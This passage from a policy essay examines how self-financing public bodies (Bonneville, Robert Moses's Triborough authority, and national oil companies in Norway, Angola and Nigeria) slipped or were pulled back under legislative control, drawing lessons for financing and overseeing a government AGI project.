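Almost every president since Ronald Reagan has proposed to sell all or part of Bonneville and its smaller sister agencies. In 1986 Congress barred the executive branch from even spending money to study a sale without congressional permission.

Bush's 2005 plan would instead have raised the agencies' rates, perhaps by 20% a year, until they matched the market. The White House expected this to bring the Treasury $12.4 billion over ten years. The Congressional Research Service's *Power Marketing Administrations* (2005) explains that the Congressional Budget Office had put the gain from market rates at $1.9 billion, partly because it assumed that Bonneville would keep the extra income in its revolving fund and spend it. Raising Bonneville's prices might therefore have made the agency richer and done little for the budget.

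In 2018 the Trump administration proposed selling the transmission lines and expected $5.2 billion for Bonneville's share, according to The Columbian's *Trump once again proposes selling BPA electric grid*. It gave up within months, and Energy Secretary Rick Perry said he would not sell without congressional approval (Flatt 2018). The administration tried again in the next year's budget, and 62 members of Congress signed a bipartisan letter of protest. The 2020 proposal also included TVA's lines. All of these plans required a change in the law that Congress would not make.

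### The 2025 staff cuts

In February 2025 the Trump administration fired about 120 Bonneville employees without needing a new law. All were in their first year or two and so had less job protection. The administration also cancelled 90 job offers and paid people to resign. These cuts were part of a government-wide programme under the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk led. *30 Bonneville Power workers get jobs back* (Goldstein-Street, 2025) reports that Bonneville lost more than 400 of its 3,100 employees within a few weeks.

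The cuts saved taxpayers nothing, because Bonneville pays its staff from electricity sales. Randy Hardy, a former administrator, pointed this out to the public broadcaster OPB (2025), and Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, made the same point in a letter to cabinet secretaries. The president still had the power to make the cuts, even though self-financing had removed the budgetary reason for them.

Customers warned that the grid might become unreliable, and within days the administration reversed about 30 of the dismissals (Plautz and Camacho, 2025, *Trump admin backpedals on public power staffing cuts*). In March, Bonneville offered the other 89 employees their jobs back, which required the Energy Department's permission, according to RTO Insider's *BPA to Restore 89 ‘Probationary’ Staff, Agency Confirms*.

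The resignations remained in effect. Sherwood (2025), in *Bonneville Power Administration offers jobs back to staff fired by Trump administration*, counted 240, while the Northwest Public Power Association's *BPA Safe From Additional Staffing Cuts, DOE’s Wright Tells House Committee* (2025) gives 194 in the first round and 162 in a second. On 7 May, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House appropriations subcommittee that there was no room for more cuts.

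So the executive reversed part of its own decision under pressure from customers, former officials and politicians in the region. The pressure worked largely because everyone understands the harm a blackout does. If a president dismissed the safety staff of an AGI project, customers might notice nothing for months, and some would welcome faster releases.

### A corporation or an office in a department

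| | TVA | Bonneville |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the cash sit? | Its own accounts at Federal Reserve or commercial banks | A fund in the Treasury |
| Who approves spending? | Its board | The administrator, under the Energy Secretary and within the budget office's apportionment and any limits from Congress |
| Who approves borrowing? | Its board, up to $30 billion of bonds | The administrator, on the Treasury's terms, up to $13.7 billion now and $17.7 billion from fiscal 2028 |
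| Who appoints and removes the managers? | The president appoints directors with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them; the board hires the chief executive | The Energy Secretary appoints the administrator, without a Senate vote |

Bonneville was easier for a president to direct than TVA. The administration cut Bonneville's staff within weeks, but to change TVA's policy it had to dismiss directors and wait for the Senate to confirm new ones. In June 2026 Wright chose Travis Kavulla, a former Montana utility regulator, as Bonneville's administrator (Drew, *Former Montana PSC commissioner tapped to lead Bonneville Power Administration*). An under secretary was due to swear him in before the end of the month.

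The president gained less from that control than he did at TVA, however, because the law fixes much of Bonneville's business, including how it prices power and who owns the lines. Congress wrote those rules for a service that hardly changes. Writing such rules for an AGI project would be much harder, and the Energy Secretary would decide whatever the law left open.

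## Robert Moses and the toll revenue of the Triborough authority

The Tennessee Valley Authority and Bonneville earned their own money but still had to give way to a president. Robert Moses, who never won an election, held out much longer. From 1934 to 1968, under five mayors, he ran a New York toll authority and used its income to build roads, bridges and parks largely as he chose.

The state legislature created the Triborough Bridge Authority in 1933 to finish a bridge linking Manhattan, the Bronx and Queens. The city had started the bridge in 1929 but run out of money. The journalist Robert Caro explained in a 1974 biography and in New Yorker articles that year how Moses turned this modest body into a source of power. A blog reposted one of the articles as *the power brokeriii* (2021).

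### An authority with an end date

A public authority is a body created by statute that borrows money to build things such as bridges and repays its lenders from tolls or fees. The first large American one was the Port of New York Authority, which New York and New Jersey set up in 1921. It could not levy taxes or pledge either state's credit, so its lenders had to rely on what its crossings earned.

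Until the 1930s, almost every American authority built one bridge, tunnel or sewer system and sold only enough bonds to pay for it. The bonds had a fixed final date. Once the authority had repaid them, it ended the tolls, gave the property to the city and closed. This made self-financing fairly safe for legislators, because an authority that earned more than expected repaid its bonds and closed sooner.

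Moses's bridges collected much more in tolls than they owed their lenders. The lower deck of the Henry Hudson Bridge, which opened in December 1936, cost about $156,000 a year in interest and repayments. At ten cents each, 1.56 million cars would cover that. Nearly 6.5 million cars crossed in 1937 and more than 10.3 million in 1938. Toll collectors' pay came to less than $50,000 a year. The Triborough Bridge took in $2.9 million in 1938 and owed its lenders about $1.8 million of that.

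Under the original law, Moses could use surplus toll revenue only to repay the bonds early. The Henry Hudson Bridge would have paid off its bonds in about ten years instead of forty, and he would then have had to hand over the bridge.

Moses saw that he could do more if he kept the toll revenue. His authorities expected to earn $4.5 million a year by 1938, about as much as the budget of the city parks department, which he also ran. According to Caro's article, that income could support $81 million of forty-year bonds at 4%, $35 million more than the authorities already owed.

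The $81 million depends on lenders accepting almost no safety margin. When Moses first went to the bankers, they wanted expected earnings of 1.75 to 2 times the yearly bond payments. On those terms, $4.5 million a year would support only $45 million to $51 million of bonds, roughly what the authorities already owed. By the late 1930s lenders might have accepted 3% interest and earnings of 1.4 times the payments, which would raise the total to about $74 million. Most of Moses's new borrowing power therefore came from lenders' growing confidence in toll bridges. An AGI authority could gain or lose borrowing power in the same way within a year if lenders changed their minds about AI revenue.

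### One sentence about refunding

In 1937 Moses drafted amendments to the Triborough act. They kept the rule that the authority would last only until it had repaid its bonds. But a later section, seemingly unrelated to that limit, now allowed the authority to sell new bonds to replace old ones, "whether the bonds to be refunded have or have not matured". The authority could also sell bonds partly to replace old ones and partly "for any other corporate purpose".

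Suppose an authority owes $50 million and has saved $50 million from tolls. Under the old pattern, it repays its lenders and closes. Under the 1937 wording, it can sell $50 million of new forty-year bonds to repay the old lenders and spend its savings on another bridge. It can do this again before the new bonds fall due, so it could remain in debt indefinitely.

Reuben Lazarus, who drafted bills for Mayor Fiorello La Guardia, told Caro that the mayor had expected authorities to build something and go out of existence. Lazarus called the sentence a "gimmick". Caro argues that Moses hid its effect because legislators would never have agreed to it. Much of the evidence for this comes from participants' memories more than thirty years later. Moses himself, quoted in Living New Deal's *Bronx-Whitestone Bridge*, described the amendment as a way to provide refinancing and construction.

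Moses did not always use this power to prolong the authority's existence. In March 1945 the Triborough Bridge Authority (1945) announced a $110 million bond sale, the largest of its kind that banks had ever underwritten. The new bonds paid 2% to 2.25%, down from 2.75% to 3.25% on the old ones. The authority kept the final repayment date at 1980 and promised to use the savings to clear the debt as early as possible. But it later borrowed for new crossings, and the continuing debt kept it in existence.

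The authority still exists. Under the current law, as published by FindLaw, it ends only when it has met all its liabilities, including the bonds of its parent body that its tolls help repay. Its property would then pass to the city.

The rule also gave Moses a reason to keep building. Friedman quotes Caro's explanation that an authority that only collected tolls would pay off its bonds and cease to exist. Moses dreaded having "nothing to do but sit around and collect nickels and dimes". A law that closed an AGI project once it had repaid its debts would give its managers a similar reason to keep borrowing to build data centres. A fixed closing date would avoid this, though lenders would then want to be repaid before that date.

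### Promises to lenders

A legislature can normally repeal any law it has passed. Moses protected the authority against this with bond covenants, its binding promises to lenders.

The authority's board issues bonds by resolution. Under current law, as given in the New York State Senate's *Bonds of the authority* (2014), the terms of the resolution become part of the authority's contract with the bondholders. These terms can cover toll levels, the use of income, the size of reserves, and limits on new borrowing. Moses wrote the authority's powers into these resolutions, which gave private investors a legal interest in preserving those powers.

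The state also made promises, which Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Authorities Law Section 563* gives in their current form. The state will not limit the authority's right to run its crossings and charge the tolls it needs until the authority has repaid its bonds. It also promises bondholders that nobody will build certain competing crossings, such as a new road bridge over the East River north of about 73rd Street. An AGI authority's lenders might well ask for a similar promise, perhaps that the state won't license a rival developer. A legislature that agreed would find it harder to end the monopoly later.

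Covenants also restrict managers. In an exhibit from a later lawsuit, published by Lone Dissent, a Port Authority official complains that old bond contracts limit how the agency can use its own revenue. Moses could accept such limits because he negotiated them.

### Why a state cannot simply repeal the promises

The Constitution's Contract Clause forbids any state to pass a law "impairing the Obligation of Contracts". Since the early nineteenth century, the Supreme Court has applied it to a state's own contracts as well as to private ones.

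The leading modern case concerns the Port Authority. In 1962 New York and New Jersey wanted it to take over a bankrupt commuter railway and build the World Trade Center. Lenders feared that more loss-making railways would follow, so the two states promised by statute that, while the bonds were outstanding, the Port Authority would not spend income pledged to lenders on more passenger railways. The promise allowed exceptions if the railways paid for themselves or total losses stayed below one-tenth of the Port Authority's reserve fund. By 1973 that limit was about $17 million, and its existing railway was losing $24.9 million a year, partly because the fare was still 30 cents.

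In 1974, during the oil crisis, both states repealed the promise, even for bonds already sold. A bank that held some of the bonds sued. New Jersey's courts sided with the state, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them, four to three, in *United States Trust Company of New York v. New Jersey* (1977).

Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the majority that a state may weaken its own financial promise only if doing so is reasonable and necessary for an important public purpose. He said judges should not simply accept the state's view of what is necessary, because the state gains financially from breaking the promise: "A governmental entity can always find a use for extra money." He thought the repeal was unnecessary because the states could have loosened the formula or taxed petrol or parking to pay for trains, and unreasonable because it was already well known in 1962 that commuter railways lose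 money.

The three dissenters thought the harm to bondholders was too small to justify such close scrutiny. Their point has some force, since the bonds kept their "A" rating and their price fell after the repeal but later recovered. In the dissenters' view, a modest loss to investors should not stop elected legislators from changing transport policy.

The ruling leaves a legislature several ways to regain control:

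- It can drop a promise for bonds that the authority has not yet sold, as the two states did in 1973.
- It can seek the bondholders' consent, which in this case meant holders of 60% of the bonds.
- It can take away the bondholders' rights and compensate them.
- It can act to protect health or safety. Blackmun wrote that a state's promise to keep a facility running could not bind it never to close the facility for those reasons.

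The last exception would matter most for an AGI authority created by a state such as California. If the legislature had promised the authority's income to lenders, it could not easily divert that money to a safety inspectorate. But it could probably still shut down a model that helped people make weapons, even if the lenders lost money. Cases between these two would be harder, such as a cap on sales that legislators defended as a safety measure and lenders called a breach of contract.

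### What happens when Congress breaks a promise

Moses's lenders could invoke the Contract Clause against the New York legislature, but a federal AGI project could not invoke it against Congress, because the clause begins "No State shall" and so binds only the states.

Congress is not entirely free, though, because the Fifth Amendment protects property, and a contract with the government can be property. In *Lynch v. United States* (1934), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not cancel insurance policies the government had sold to soldiers merely to save money. A year later, in *Perry v. United States*, it said that Congress could not repudiate the terms on which it had borrowed, as it had done by cancelling the government's promise to repay bonds in gold. But John Perry, the bondholder who sued, recovered nothing extra because he had not shown a loss.

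In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised healthy savings banks favourable accounting rules in return for taking over failing ones, and Congress then abolished the rules. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the banks damages, but the new law stayed in force. Courts also presume that a statute is not a contract unless Congress clearly meant it to be one. In 1985 the Supreme Court applied this presumption to reject private railways' claim that the law creating Amtrak gave them a contract.

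Lenders to a federal AGI corporation could therefore probably win damages if Congress broke a covenant, but not prevent the breach. Suppose the corporation had $50 billion of bonds outstanding and Congress took away income promised to the lenders. If the bonds lost 4% of their value, the damages might be about $2 billion, which would not be a serious obstacle to a Congress alarmed by the project. The same is probably true of the Tennessee Valley Authority's promises to its lenders.

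### What the tolls bought

Moses's first advantage over mayors was having plans ready. The legislature had never paid him to design projects it had not approved, but with toll money he could employ engineers permanently, choose a route, draw up the plans and wait until federal money or public impatience made politicians want a road quickly. The city had too few engineers to prepare an alternative and no money to build one. If a mayor objected, Moses could withdraw his offer, and the mayor would have to explain why the city had lost a bridge.

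Moses also shared out $1 million a year of the authority's money among city and state politicians and their associates, according to how much influence they had. The introduction to *The Power Broker* (Caro, 1974) puts the annual spending at $250,000 on public relations retainers, $250,000 on legal fees and $500,000 on insurance commissions. The payments were legal, and Caro describes Moses himself as honest about money. The recipients then opposed any attempt to reduce his power.

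Banks wanted the authority's deposits and bonds. Under the New York State Senate's *Moneys of the authority*, the authority chooses which banks hold its cash, and the bond law lets it sell bonds privately at a price it sets. Caro calculates that Moses paid $40 million more interest than he needed to on a single bridge. Moses (1955) telegraphed Governor Averell Harriman to urge him to support bills in Congress that would let commercial banks underwrite authority bonds. Contractors and unions lobbied for Moses's projects because they wanted the building work. He could get all these groups to press a mayor at once.

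Moses had enough power to make a mayor reverse a decision about appointments. Robert Wagner had planned to leave Moses off the city planning commission, but on the day Wagner took office in 1954, Moses walked into Wagner's office and pushed a blank appointment form across the desk, and Wagner signed it.

The newspapers repeated Moses's claim that authorities were above politics and cost taxpayers nothing. Few people could check this, since the courts allowed authorities to keep their records closed, as private companies could. The law let the comptroller examine Triborough's accounts, but that did not help reporters or voters.

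Caro argues that the public did pay. He counts hundreds of millions of dollars in state loans that nobody expected the authorities to repay, hundreds of millions more for land the city bought, and billions for roads leading to the toll crossings. The Triborough Bridge Authority itself told investors in 1945 that it expected more traffic partly because of government road-building plans. A state AGI project could also look self-financing if taxpayers paid for its power lines and land.

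### The limits of Moses's power

President Franklin Roosevelt, an old enemy of Moses, tried to remove him from the authority in 1935, when the Triborough Bridge still depended on federal money. Roosevelt's administration threatened to withhold the money, but he backed down after a public outcry. The bridge collected its first tolls the following year, so Moses's popularity protected him before toll revenue could.

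Roosevelt's administration had more success against Moses in 1939. Moses wanted a bridge from Brooklyn to the Battery, at the southern tip of Manhattan, where the city had planned a tunnel. Because ships used the water below, he needed a permit from the War Department. The department refused, saying that an enemy could bomb the bridge and trap warships in the Brooklyn Navy Yard. Two older bridges already stood between the yard and the sea, so many people suspected that Roosevelt was acting on a grudge against Moses. Whatever the motive, the authority's money did not help Moses without the permit. The city's tunnel authority built the tunnel instead, although Moses later absorbed that authority into his own.

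Nelson Rockefeller, who became governor in 1959, was harder to pressure than his predecessors because he had a fortune of his own and did not need favours from Moses. In 1962 Moses threatened to resign from his state parks posts, as he had often done to get his way. Rockefeller accepted the resignation, but Moses remained in charge of the Triborough authority.

Rockefeller then set out to use the Triborough authority's surplus to subsidise the subways and commuter railways. The legislature voted to put the authority under a new regional body, now the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA). The covenants in the authority's bonds seemed to prevent this, and the bondholders' trustee, Chase Manhattan Bank, could enforce them. The governor's brother David was head of the bank. Early in 1968 Chase agreed to a settlement that gave the bondholders better terms, and the merger went ahead on 1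 March. Moses had supported the merger because he expected an important role afterwards, but he got only a consultancy.

The covenants protected the lenders' money, so Moses had no claim of his own once the lenders were satisfied. A director of an AGI project who relied on bondholders to keep him in office could lose that protection, because the bondholders would give it up if they were paid enough.

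| | Triborough under Moses | Since 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the cash sit? | In banks that the authority chooses | In banks that the authority chooses, with the surplus going to public transport |
| Who approves spending? | The authority's board, which Moses led | The members of the MTA's board, who also serve as the authority's |
| Who approves borrowing? | The board, within its promises to lenders | The same MTA members, within those promises |
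| Who appoints and removes the managers? | The mayor appoints board members for fixed terms | The governor appoints MTA members with the state senate's consent |

New York could have kept closer control of Triborough's money from the start. *Moneys of the authority* (New York State Senate, 2014), the equivalent law for the State Bridge Authority, sends all of that authority's money to the comptroller, who pays it out when the chairman asks. A similar rule for an AGI authority would be easy to draft and would at least let an outside official see each payment.

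### Was it Moses or the authority?

Moses answered Caro's articles in August 1974 with a long typed statement defending his record, and Caro replied the same day. Caro's view prevailed for decades. Ballon and Jackson's *Robert Moses and the Modern City* describes how the press admired Moses in the 1930s and 1940s, and how his standing fell in the 1950s and reached its low with Caro's biography. The book, which accompanied three exhibitions in New York in 2007, was part of a revival of his reputation. Architect's *An Indecisive Democracy* connects that revival to a longing for officials who could get large projects built.

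The historians mainly object that Caro credits one man with changes that happened across the country. Interstate highways, urban renewal and public housing caused much of the demolition that New Yorkers blamed on Moses, and the federal government paid for all three. Other American cities built motorways through poor neighbourhoods without anyone like him. Joel Schwartz argued in *The New York Approach* (1993) that Moses carried out plans that the city's liberal reformers and universities wanted. Elected officials also had to approve many of his schemes, and in 1962 they rejected his expressway across lower Manhattan.

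These are good objections to Caro's account of how New York changed, but they apply less to his account of the authority. Federal money explains why there was so much to build, but not how one unelected official stayed in charge of so much of it for 34 years. Caro's evidence on that point, the surplus and the fees, largely holds up.

The Port Authority is a partial test of how much Moses's long tenure depended on Moses himself, because it had similar finances and a different manager. Austin Tobin ran it from 1942 to 1972, almost as long as Moses ran Triborough. When a House committee demanded its internal records in 1960, Tobin refused to hand over many of them. A court convicted him of contempt of Congress, but an appeals court overturned the conviction. Tobin was far less famous than Moses and held far fewer public offices, which suggests that toll income and long-term bonds can keep a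 capable manager in place without fame or other offices.

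## National oil companies in Norway, Angola and Nigeria

A national oil company, which a state owns to produce or sell its oil, can handle a large share of government revenue, whereas Robert Moses's tolls were small beside New York City's budget. Norway's parliament, the Storting, voted in 1972 to set up a national oil company called Statoil. By the early 1980s, forecasts suggested that Statoil might control a third of government revenue by about 2000, according to Krogh's *Curbing the cash flow*, a history from the Norwegian Petroleum Museum. Conservative politicians warned that Statoil was becoming a "state within the state".

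In at least 25 countries, the national oil company took in money equal to a fifth or more of government revenue, according to *Massive and Misunderstood* (2019), a report by the Natural Resource Governance Institute, a research group that campaigns for open accounts in oil and mining.

### How the company gets ahead of its government

Suppose a national oil company sells $10 billion of the state's oil in a year (the figures are invented). The buyers pay the company. It deducts $3 billion for production costs, and the oil ministry cannot tell whether that is too much, because the engineers who could judge it work for the company. The president wants a railway and cheap petrol, so the company spends another $2 billion on them. It sends the remaining $5 billion to the treasury, and parliament debates how to spend it.

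The railway may be a good one, but parliament never voted on it or compared it with spending on schools or hospitals. Economists call this quasi-fiscal spending, meaning that a state company pays for something that would normally go through the budget.

An AGI authority could end up in the same position quite easily. Customers' payments would reach it before they reached the treasury, and it would employ most of the people in government who understood advanced models. If it gave the intelligence agencies free model access and covered the cost from commercial sales, Congress would see a smaller surplus but no line in any budget for the service.

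### Norway's change of owner

Statoil's first chief executive, Arve Johnsen, was an experienced Labour politician. In *Norway's Evolving Champion*, Thurber and Istad describe how the company under Johnsen used its political strength to win special advantages in oil licences. Officials at the petroleum ministry resented Statoil because it could get politicians to approve its plans before the ministry's assessment could influence the decision. When the Conservatives took office in 1981 and promised to curb the company, many of those officials supported them.

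The government appointed a commission led by a Supreme Court judge, Jens Christian Mellbye, and gave it a narrow mandate that closely followed the Conservative programme. After a year, the commission unanimously proposed sending a large part of Statoil's revenue directly to the Treasury. People inside Statoil told a Labour newspaper that this was an amputation rather than a wing-clipping.

Several companies usually share a Norwegian oil field, and each pays a percentage of the costs and receives the same percentage of the oil. Before the reform, Statoil held the state's percentage as its own. On 1 January 1985 the state took direct ownership of much of it, as the State's Direct Financial Interest (SDFI). According to Petoro, the company that now manages the SDFI, about half of Statoil's interests were transferred.

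A rule change cut Statoil's share of the Gullfaks field's earnings from 85% to 12% and gave the Treasury 73%, as Kvadsheim records in *From Statoil to the State*.

The costs moved too. *Ownership of Statoil and Future Management of the SDFI*, a proposal Norway's Ministry of Petroleum and Energy sent to the Storting in 2000–2001, explains that the Storting had to appropriate money each year for the state's share of investment and running costs. This restored, for this part of the oil business, the annual vote that Statoil's earnings had made unnecessary.

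Statoil still managed the state's interests day to day. It sold the state's oil along with its own and cast a single vote for both in each field's partnership. An official board set the price Statoil paid the state for its oil, to prevent underpayment. The Auditor General audited the state's accounts. The reform did not tighten political control over Statoil itself, because the government wanted the company to keep its commercial freedom.

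### What the compromise cost

The government had the votes to impose the reform, but in March 1984 Labour offered to negotiate. The party leaders reached a deal in four meetings over two weeks, and the Storting approved it unanimously on 8 June. To get the agreement, the government let Statoil keep its whole share of Statfjord, its most important source of income. The field was so cheap to run that it earned well even when oil prices were low.

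The oil price collapsed in 1986, just after the reform had made the state the main owner of expensive projects that were still under construction, while Statoil went on collecting revenue from the Statfjord field. For a time the reform made the company richer and the Treasury poorer, although it was intended to do the opposite.

The ministry's figures show that the Storting waited years for large surpluses from the holding. In the holding's first 15 years the state invested about 302 billion kroner in it, at 2000 prices. In 1994 receipts and spending were both 43 billion kroner. The large surpluses began in 1996, and the ministry expected about 98 billion kroner in 2000.

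A legislature that took over an AGI project's income would also have to pay its computing bills. In a year when revenue did not cover them, it would have to make up the difference or stop the training. Some legislators would surely prefer a self-financing project because they would never have to vote on that choice.

### Private shareholders and Petoro

In April 2001 Norway's main parties agreed to offer for sale up to a third of Statoil and 21.5% of the state holding (Snieckus 2001, *Norway edges closer to finalizing Statoil, SDFI sell down*). The planned sale made Statoil unsuitable to manage the state's oil, because Norway's constitution requires the government to supervise state property. As sole shareholder, the petroleum minister had appointed most of Statoil's board and could instruct the company, but he would lose the power to instruct it once it had private shareholders.

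Statoil wanted to change the arrangement too. Its board complained that the company bore the cost of managing state reserves three times as large as its own, and that it did not always profit from getting the most value for the state.

The Storting created Petoro, a small company wholly owned by the state, in May 2001. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's English text of the petroleum law, *Act 29 November 1996 No. 72 relating to petroleum activities* (1996), sets out Petoro's rules. Revenue from the state's fields belongs to the state, and appropriations cover the costs of the fields and of Petoro. Petoro may not borrow or give security without the Storting's consent. The ministry may give it instructions, and it must submit its yearly plans and the main features of its budget to the minister.

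Petoro reported that the holding brought the state 243 billion kroner (about $26 billion) in 2025. The government valued it at 1.41 trillion kroner in August 2026, according to OE Digital's *Norwegian Oil Licenses Value at $150b*. Statoil, renamed Equinor in 2018, now supplies little of the state's oil income directly. Its dividend made up about 5% of the 656 billion kroner that Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues* estimated for 2025. Nearly all the rest came from taxes and the state holding, and Equinor's board has no say over how the state uses that money.

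### The $32 billion in Angola's accounts

Angola's state oil company, Sonangol, sold the state's share of the oil and was supposed to pass the proceeds to the budget. In October 2011 the International Monetary Fund, which was lending to Angola, reported a gap of about $32 billion in the government's accounts for 2007 to 2010, equal to about a quarter of the country's output in 2011. The government's recorded surplus was far larger than its bank balances and debts could account for.

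Angola's government denied that anyone had lost the money. It said that Sonangol had kept oil revenue it owed to the budget, spent it on housing, railways and other public works, and recorded the spending badly. The IMF found early in 2012 that this explained a large part of the gap. By May the authorities had accounted for $27.2 billion of a revised total of $31.4 billion, leaving $4.2 billion unexplained, according to SADOCC (2012), an Austrian documentation centre on southern Africa.

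Campaigners concentrated on the unexplained money. Bretton Woods Project's *IMF approves Angola funding* (2012) reports that Human Rights Watch and the Revenue Watch Institute asked the IMF to withhold its next payment until Angola accounted for the whole sum, but the IMF released $133 million anyway. The $27.2 billion that was identified matters more for legislative control, because a company and a president chose what to build with it, even if all of it was spent on something useful. "Identified" also meant only that officials could say what the money was spent on, not that Angola had paid a fair price.

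Audited accounts did not prevent off-budget spending in Angola. The IMF's *Press Release No. 11/405* notes that the country's state oil companies were already publishing audited statements in 2011. An auditor can confirm that a company paid for a railway, but is not responsible for asking why the payment was missing from the national budget.

Angola promised the IMF that it would reconcile Sonangol's payments with the budget and gradually end the company's spending for the state. A decree ordered most of that spending to stop in 2012, except fuel subsidies and repayments of some foreign credit. Sonangol's managers still depended on the president. In 2016 José Eduardo dos Santos, who had ruled since 1979, put his daughter Isabel in charge of the company. His successor, João Lourenço, dismissed her in November 2017, and in 2019 his government gave Sonangol's power over oil licences to a new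 agency.

In December 2018 the IMF approved a further three-year programme, worth about $3.7 billion at the time, partly to improve governance. It had paid out about $3.9 billion by June 2021 (IMF, 2021). Most of the pressure on Sonangol thus came from a foreign lender and, later, a new president, with little from Angola's parliament. A lender can apply such pressure only while a government needs its money, and a rich country's AGI project might never need outside funding.

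### The missing billions in Nigeria

Nigeria's constitution requires most federal revenue to go into the Federation Account, which the federal, state and local governments share. The Nigerian National Petroleum Corporation (NNPC) sold the state's crude oil, but it deducted money for fuel subsidies, pipeline losses and its own costs before paying the rest into the account.

In late 2013 the central bank governor, Lamido Sanusi, wrote to President Goodluck Jonathan that NNPC had failed to pay in $49.8 billion. He later cut the figure to $12 billion and then raised it to $20 billion, Okay.ng reported. He told a parliamentary inquiry that NNPC had sold $67 billion of oil, according to BusinessDay. The changing figures hurt his case, but they also show how little even the head of the central bank could find out about the state's largest source of income. *Anatomy of a Nigerian Oil Scandal* (Inside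 Energy & Environment, 2015) describes how he lost his job over the affair.

The government then hired the accounting firm PwC, which finished its *Investigative Forensic Audit into the Allegations of Unremitted Funds* (2015) in February 2015. The audit covered January 2012 to July 2013, when the state's oil brought in about $69.3 billion. NNPC had remitted $50.8 billion of that. PwC concluded that NNPC and a subsidiary still owed $1.48 billion, according to SweetCrude Reports' *PwC report* (2015). The oil minister said the audit vindicated her. Sanusi thought the main findings did not answer some of his questions, BusinessDay reported.

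PwC's audit left most of the $18.5 billion difference with NNPC as deductions, and warned that NNPC's founding law appeared to give it a blank cheque to spend its income. The Natural Resource Governance Institute objected that PwC had only matched up revenue figures and had not done a forensic audit. PwC had limited access to information, relied mostly on documents from NNPC and others, and did not examine many of Sanusi's claims, including those about deals that swapped crude oil for petrol. Nigeria's transparency agency separately put NNPC's unexplained remittances at $21 billion, according to CFR's *Nigerian Corruption Exposed*.

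### A law that made the deductions legal

In 2021 Nigeria's parliament passed the Petroleum Industry Act, which turned NNPC into a limited company that was supposed to run like a business. The act also wrote generous deductions into law. Under many Nigerian contracts, an oil company pays for drilling, recovers its costs from the first oil produced, and splits the remaining "profit oil" with the state. *Tinubu Signs Executive Order on Direct Remittance of Oil Revenues* (Elumoye and Addeh, 2026) reports that NNPC kept 30% of the state's profit oil as a management fee and another 30% to explore new areas.

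On those terms, of every $100 of profit oil due to the state, NNPC held $60 and the Federation Account got $40. NNPC could also keep 20% of its profits for working capital and investment.

President Bola Tinubu ended most of NNPC's deductions from oil revenue with an executive order. From 13 February 2026, oil contractors had to pay royalties, taxes and the state's profit oil directly to the Federation Account, according to The ICIR's *Tinubu strips NNPC of power to deduct revenue* (2026). NNPC also lost the management fee and the exploration money. As in Norway, the government changed who received the money first, but it acted much faster.

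The order's legal footing is weaker than that of Norway's reform. Odeyinka notes in *8 Major Highlights of President Tinubu’s Executive Order* that an act of parliament provides for the deductions. The presidency argues that the constitution overrides that act. The finance ministry calls the order an interim measure until parliament amends the law, according to Nairametrics' *Tinubu signs Executive Order to suspend NNPCL fees, redirect oil revenues* (2026). Until then, a later president could cancel the order without parliament's approval.

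Within months of President Tinubu's direct remittance order, governments were receiving record sums. By June 2026 NNPC was short of cash and had cancelled foreign training for its staff, according to Olaoluwa's *NNPCL battles liquidity pressure under Tinubu’s direct revenue remittance order*. A company that does unpaid work for its government can claim that the government owes it money, and the two sides still dispute who owes what. NNPC's chief executive said it paid 19.5 trillion naira into the Federation Account between April 2025 and June 2026, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). But NNPC's accounts list 11.2 trillion naira that the Federation owes it, as Mojeed (2026) reports in *NNPC’s Federation receivables fall to ₦11.2 trillion after energy security costs offset*.

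### Who holds the money now

| | Norway's state holding, under Petoro | Equinor | Sonangol, 2007–2010 | NNPC since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the cash sit? | In government accounts at the central bank | In its own accounts | In its own accounts, until it paid the Treasury | Contractors' payments go to the Federation Account; NNPC holds its commercial income |
| Who approves spending? | The Storting, each year | Its board | Its managers, on the government's wishes | Its board, for its own income |
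| Who approves borrowing? | The Storting | Its board | Its managers and the government | Its board |
| Who appoints and removes the managers? | The minister appoints Petoro's board | A corporate assembly elects the board; the state owns about two-thirds of the shares | The president | The president appoints the board |

### Was it the rules or the country?

Reformers have often tried to copy Norway, which divided the work between an oil company, a ministry that set policy and a directorate that regulated the industry. *Norway's evolving champion* (2012), the version of Thurber and Istad's study in *Oil and Governance*, notes that a Nigerian reform plan closely resembled this design, but also that oil companies in countries with other designs had performed well. The book, edited by David Victor, David Hults and Mark Thurber, compares 15 national oil companies.

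*Exporting the "Norwegian Model"* (2011), by Thurber, Hults and Patrick Heller, covers ten oil-producing countries. Dividing the roles worked where officials were capable and political parties competed strongly. Where one leader faced no serious challenge, a single company could often combine the roles adequately, although this might not survive a change of leader. Where officials lacked skill, Thurber, Hults and Heller thought it might be better to keep the roles together until they gained it. The study assessed how well each country developed its oil, so a company could do well by that measure while withholding information from parliament.

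Thurber and Istad give most of the credit in Norway to its mature democracy and its officials' experience of regulating other natural resources, both of which predated the oil. Those officials learned the oil business themselves, so they did not have to take Statoil's word for everything. The 1985 reform fits this account well, because voters could elect a government that disliked Statoil, and Labour kept the new system when it returned to power. Norwegian civil servants who complained about the oil company got a minister who agreed with them, while Nigeria's central bank governor lost his job after complaining about his country's oil company.

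Norway had the same parliament and much the same civil service in 1980 as in 1986. Those institutions had let Statoil hold the state's share of the oil fields as its own, and it took a new rule to redirect the money. Nigeria's experience in 2026 also suggests that a rule about who gets paid first can work for a while in a country with much weaker institutions. Three countries are too few to settle whether the rule or the institutions matter more, particularly since Angola had just come out of a long civil war. Most plausibly, the payment rule determines where the money goes, and a country's institutions determine whether anyone adopts the rule and keeps it when the company and its allies object.

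The United States already has something like Norway's rule, since agencies must hand their receipts to the Treasury unless a law exempts them. An AGI project would become a "state within the state" only if Congress granted the exemption or if nobody enforced the rule. Congress would find it harder to secure the expertise to oversee the project. Norway kept a capable regulator and could compare Statoil's costs with those of two other Norwegian oil companies, Norsk Hydro and Saga Petroleum. A country that merged its AI companies into one project would lose that comparison, and most of the people qualified to check the project's claims would work for it.

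## Venezuela's oil company and Chávez's off-budget funds

Venezuela's national oil company, Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA), escaped legislative control twice. Until 2002, its managers kept a growing share of its income away from elected governments. After that, President Hugo Chávez spent much of the income himself, and little of it went through the legislature.

### A company that ran itself

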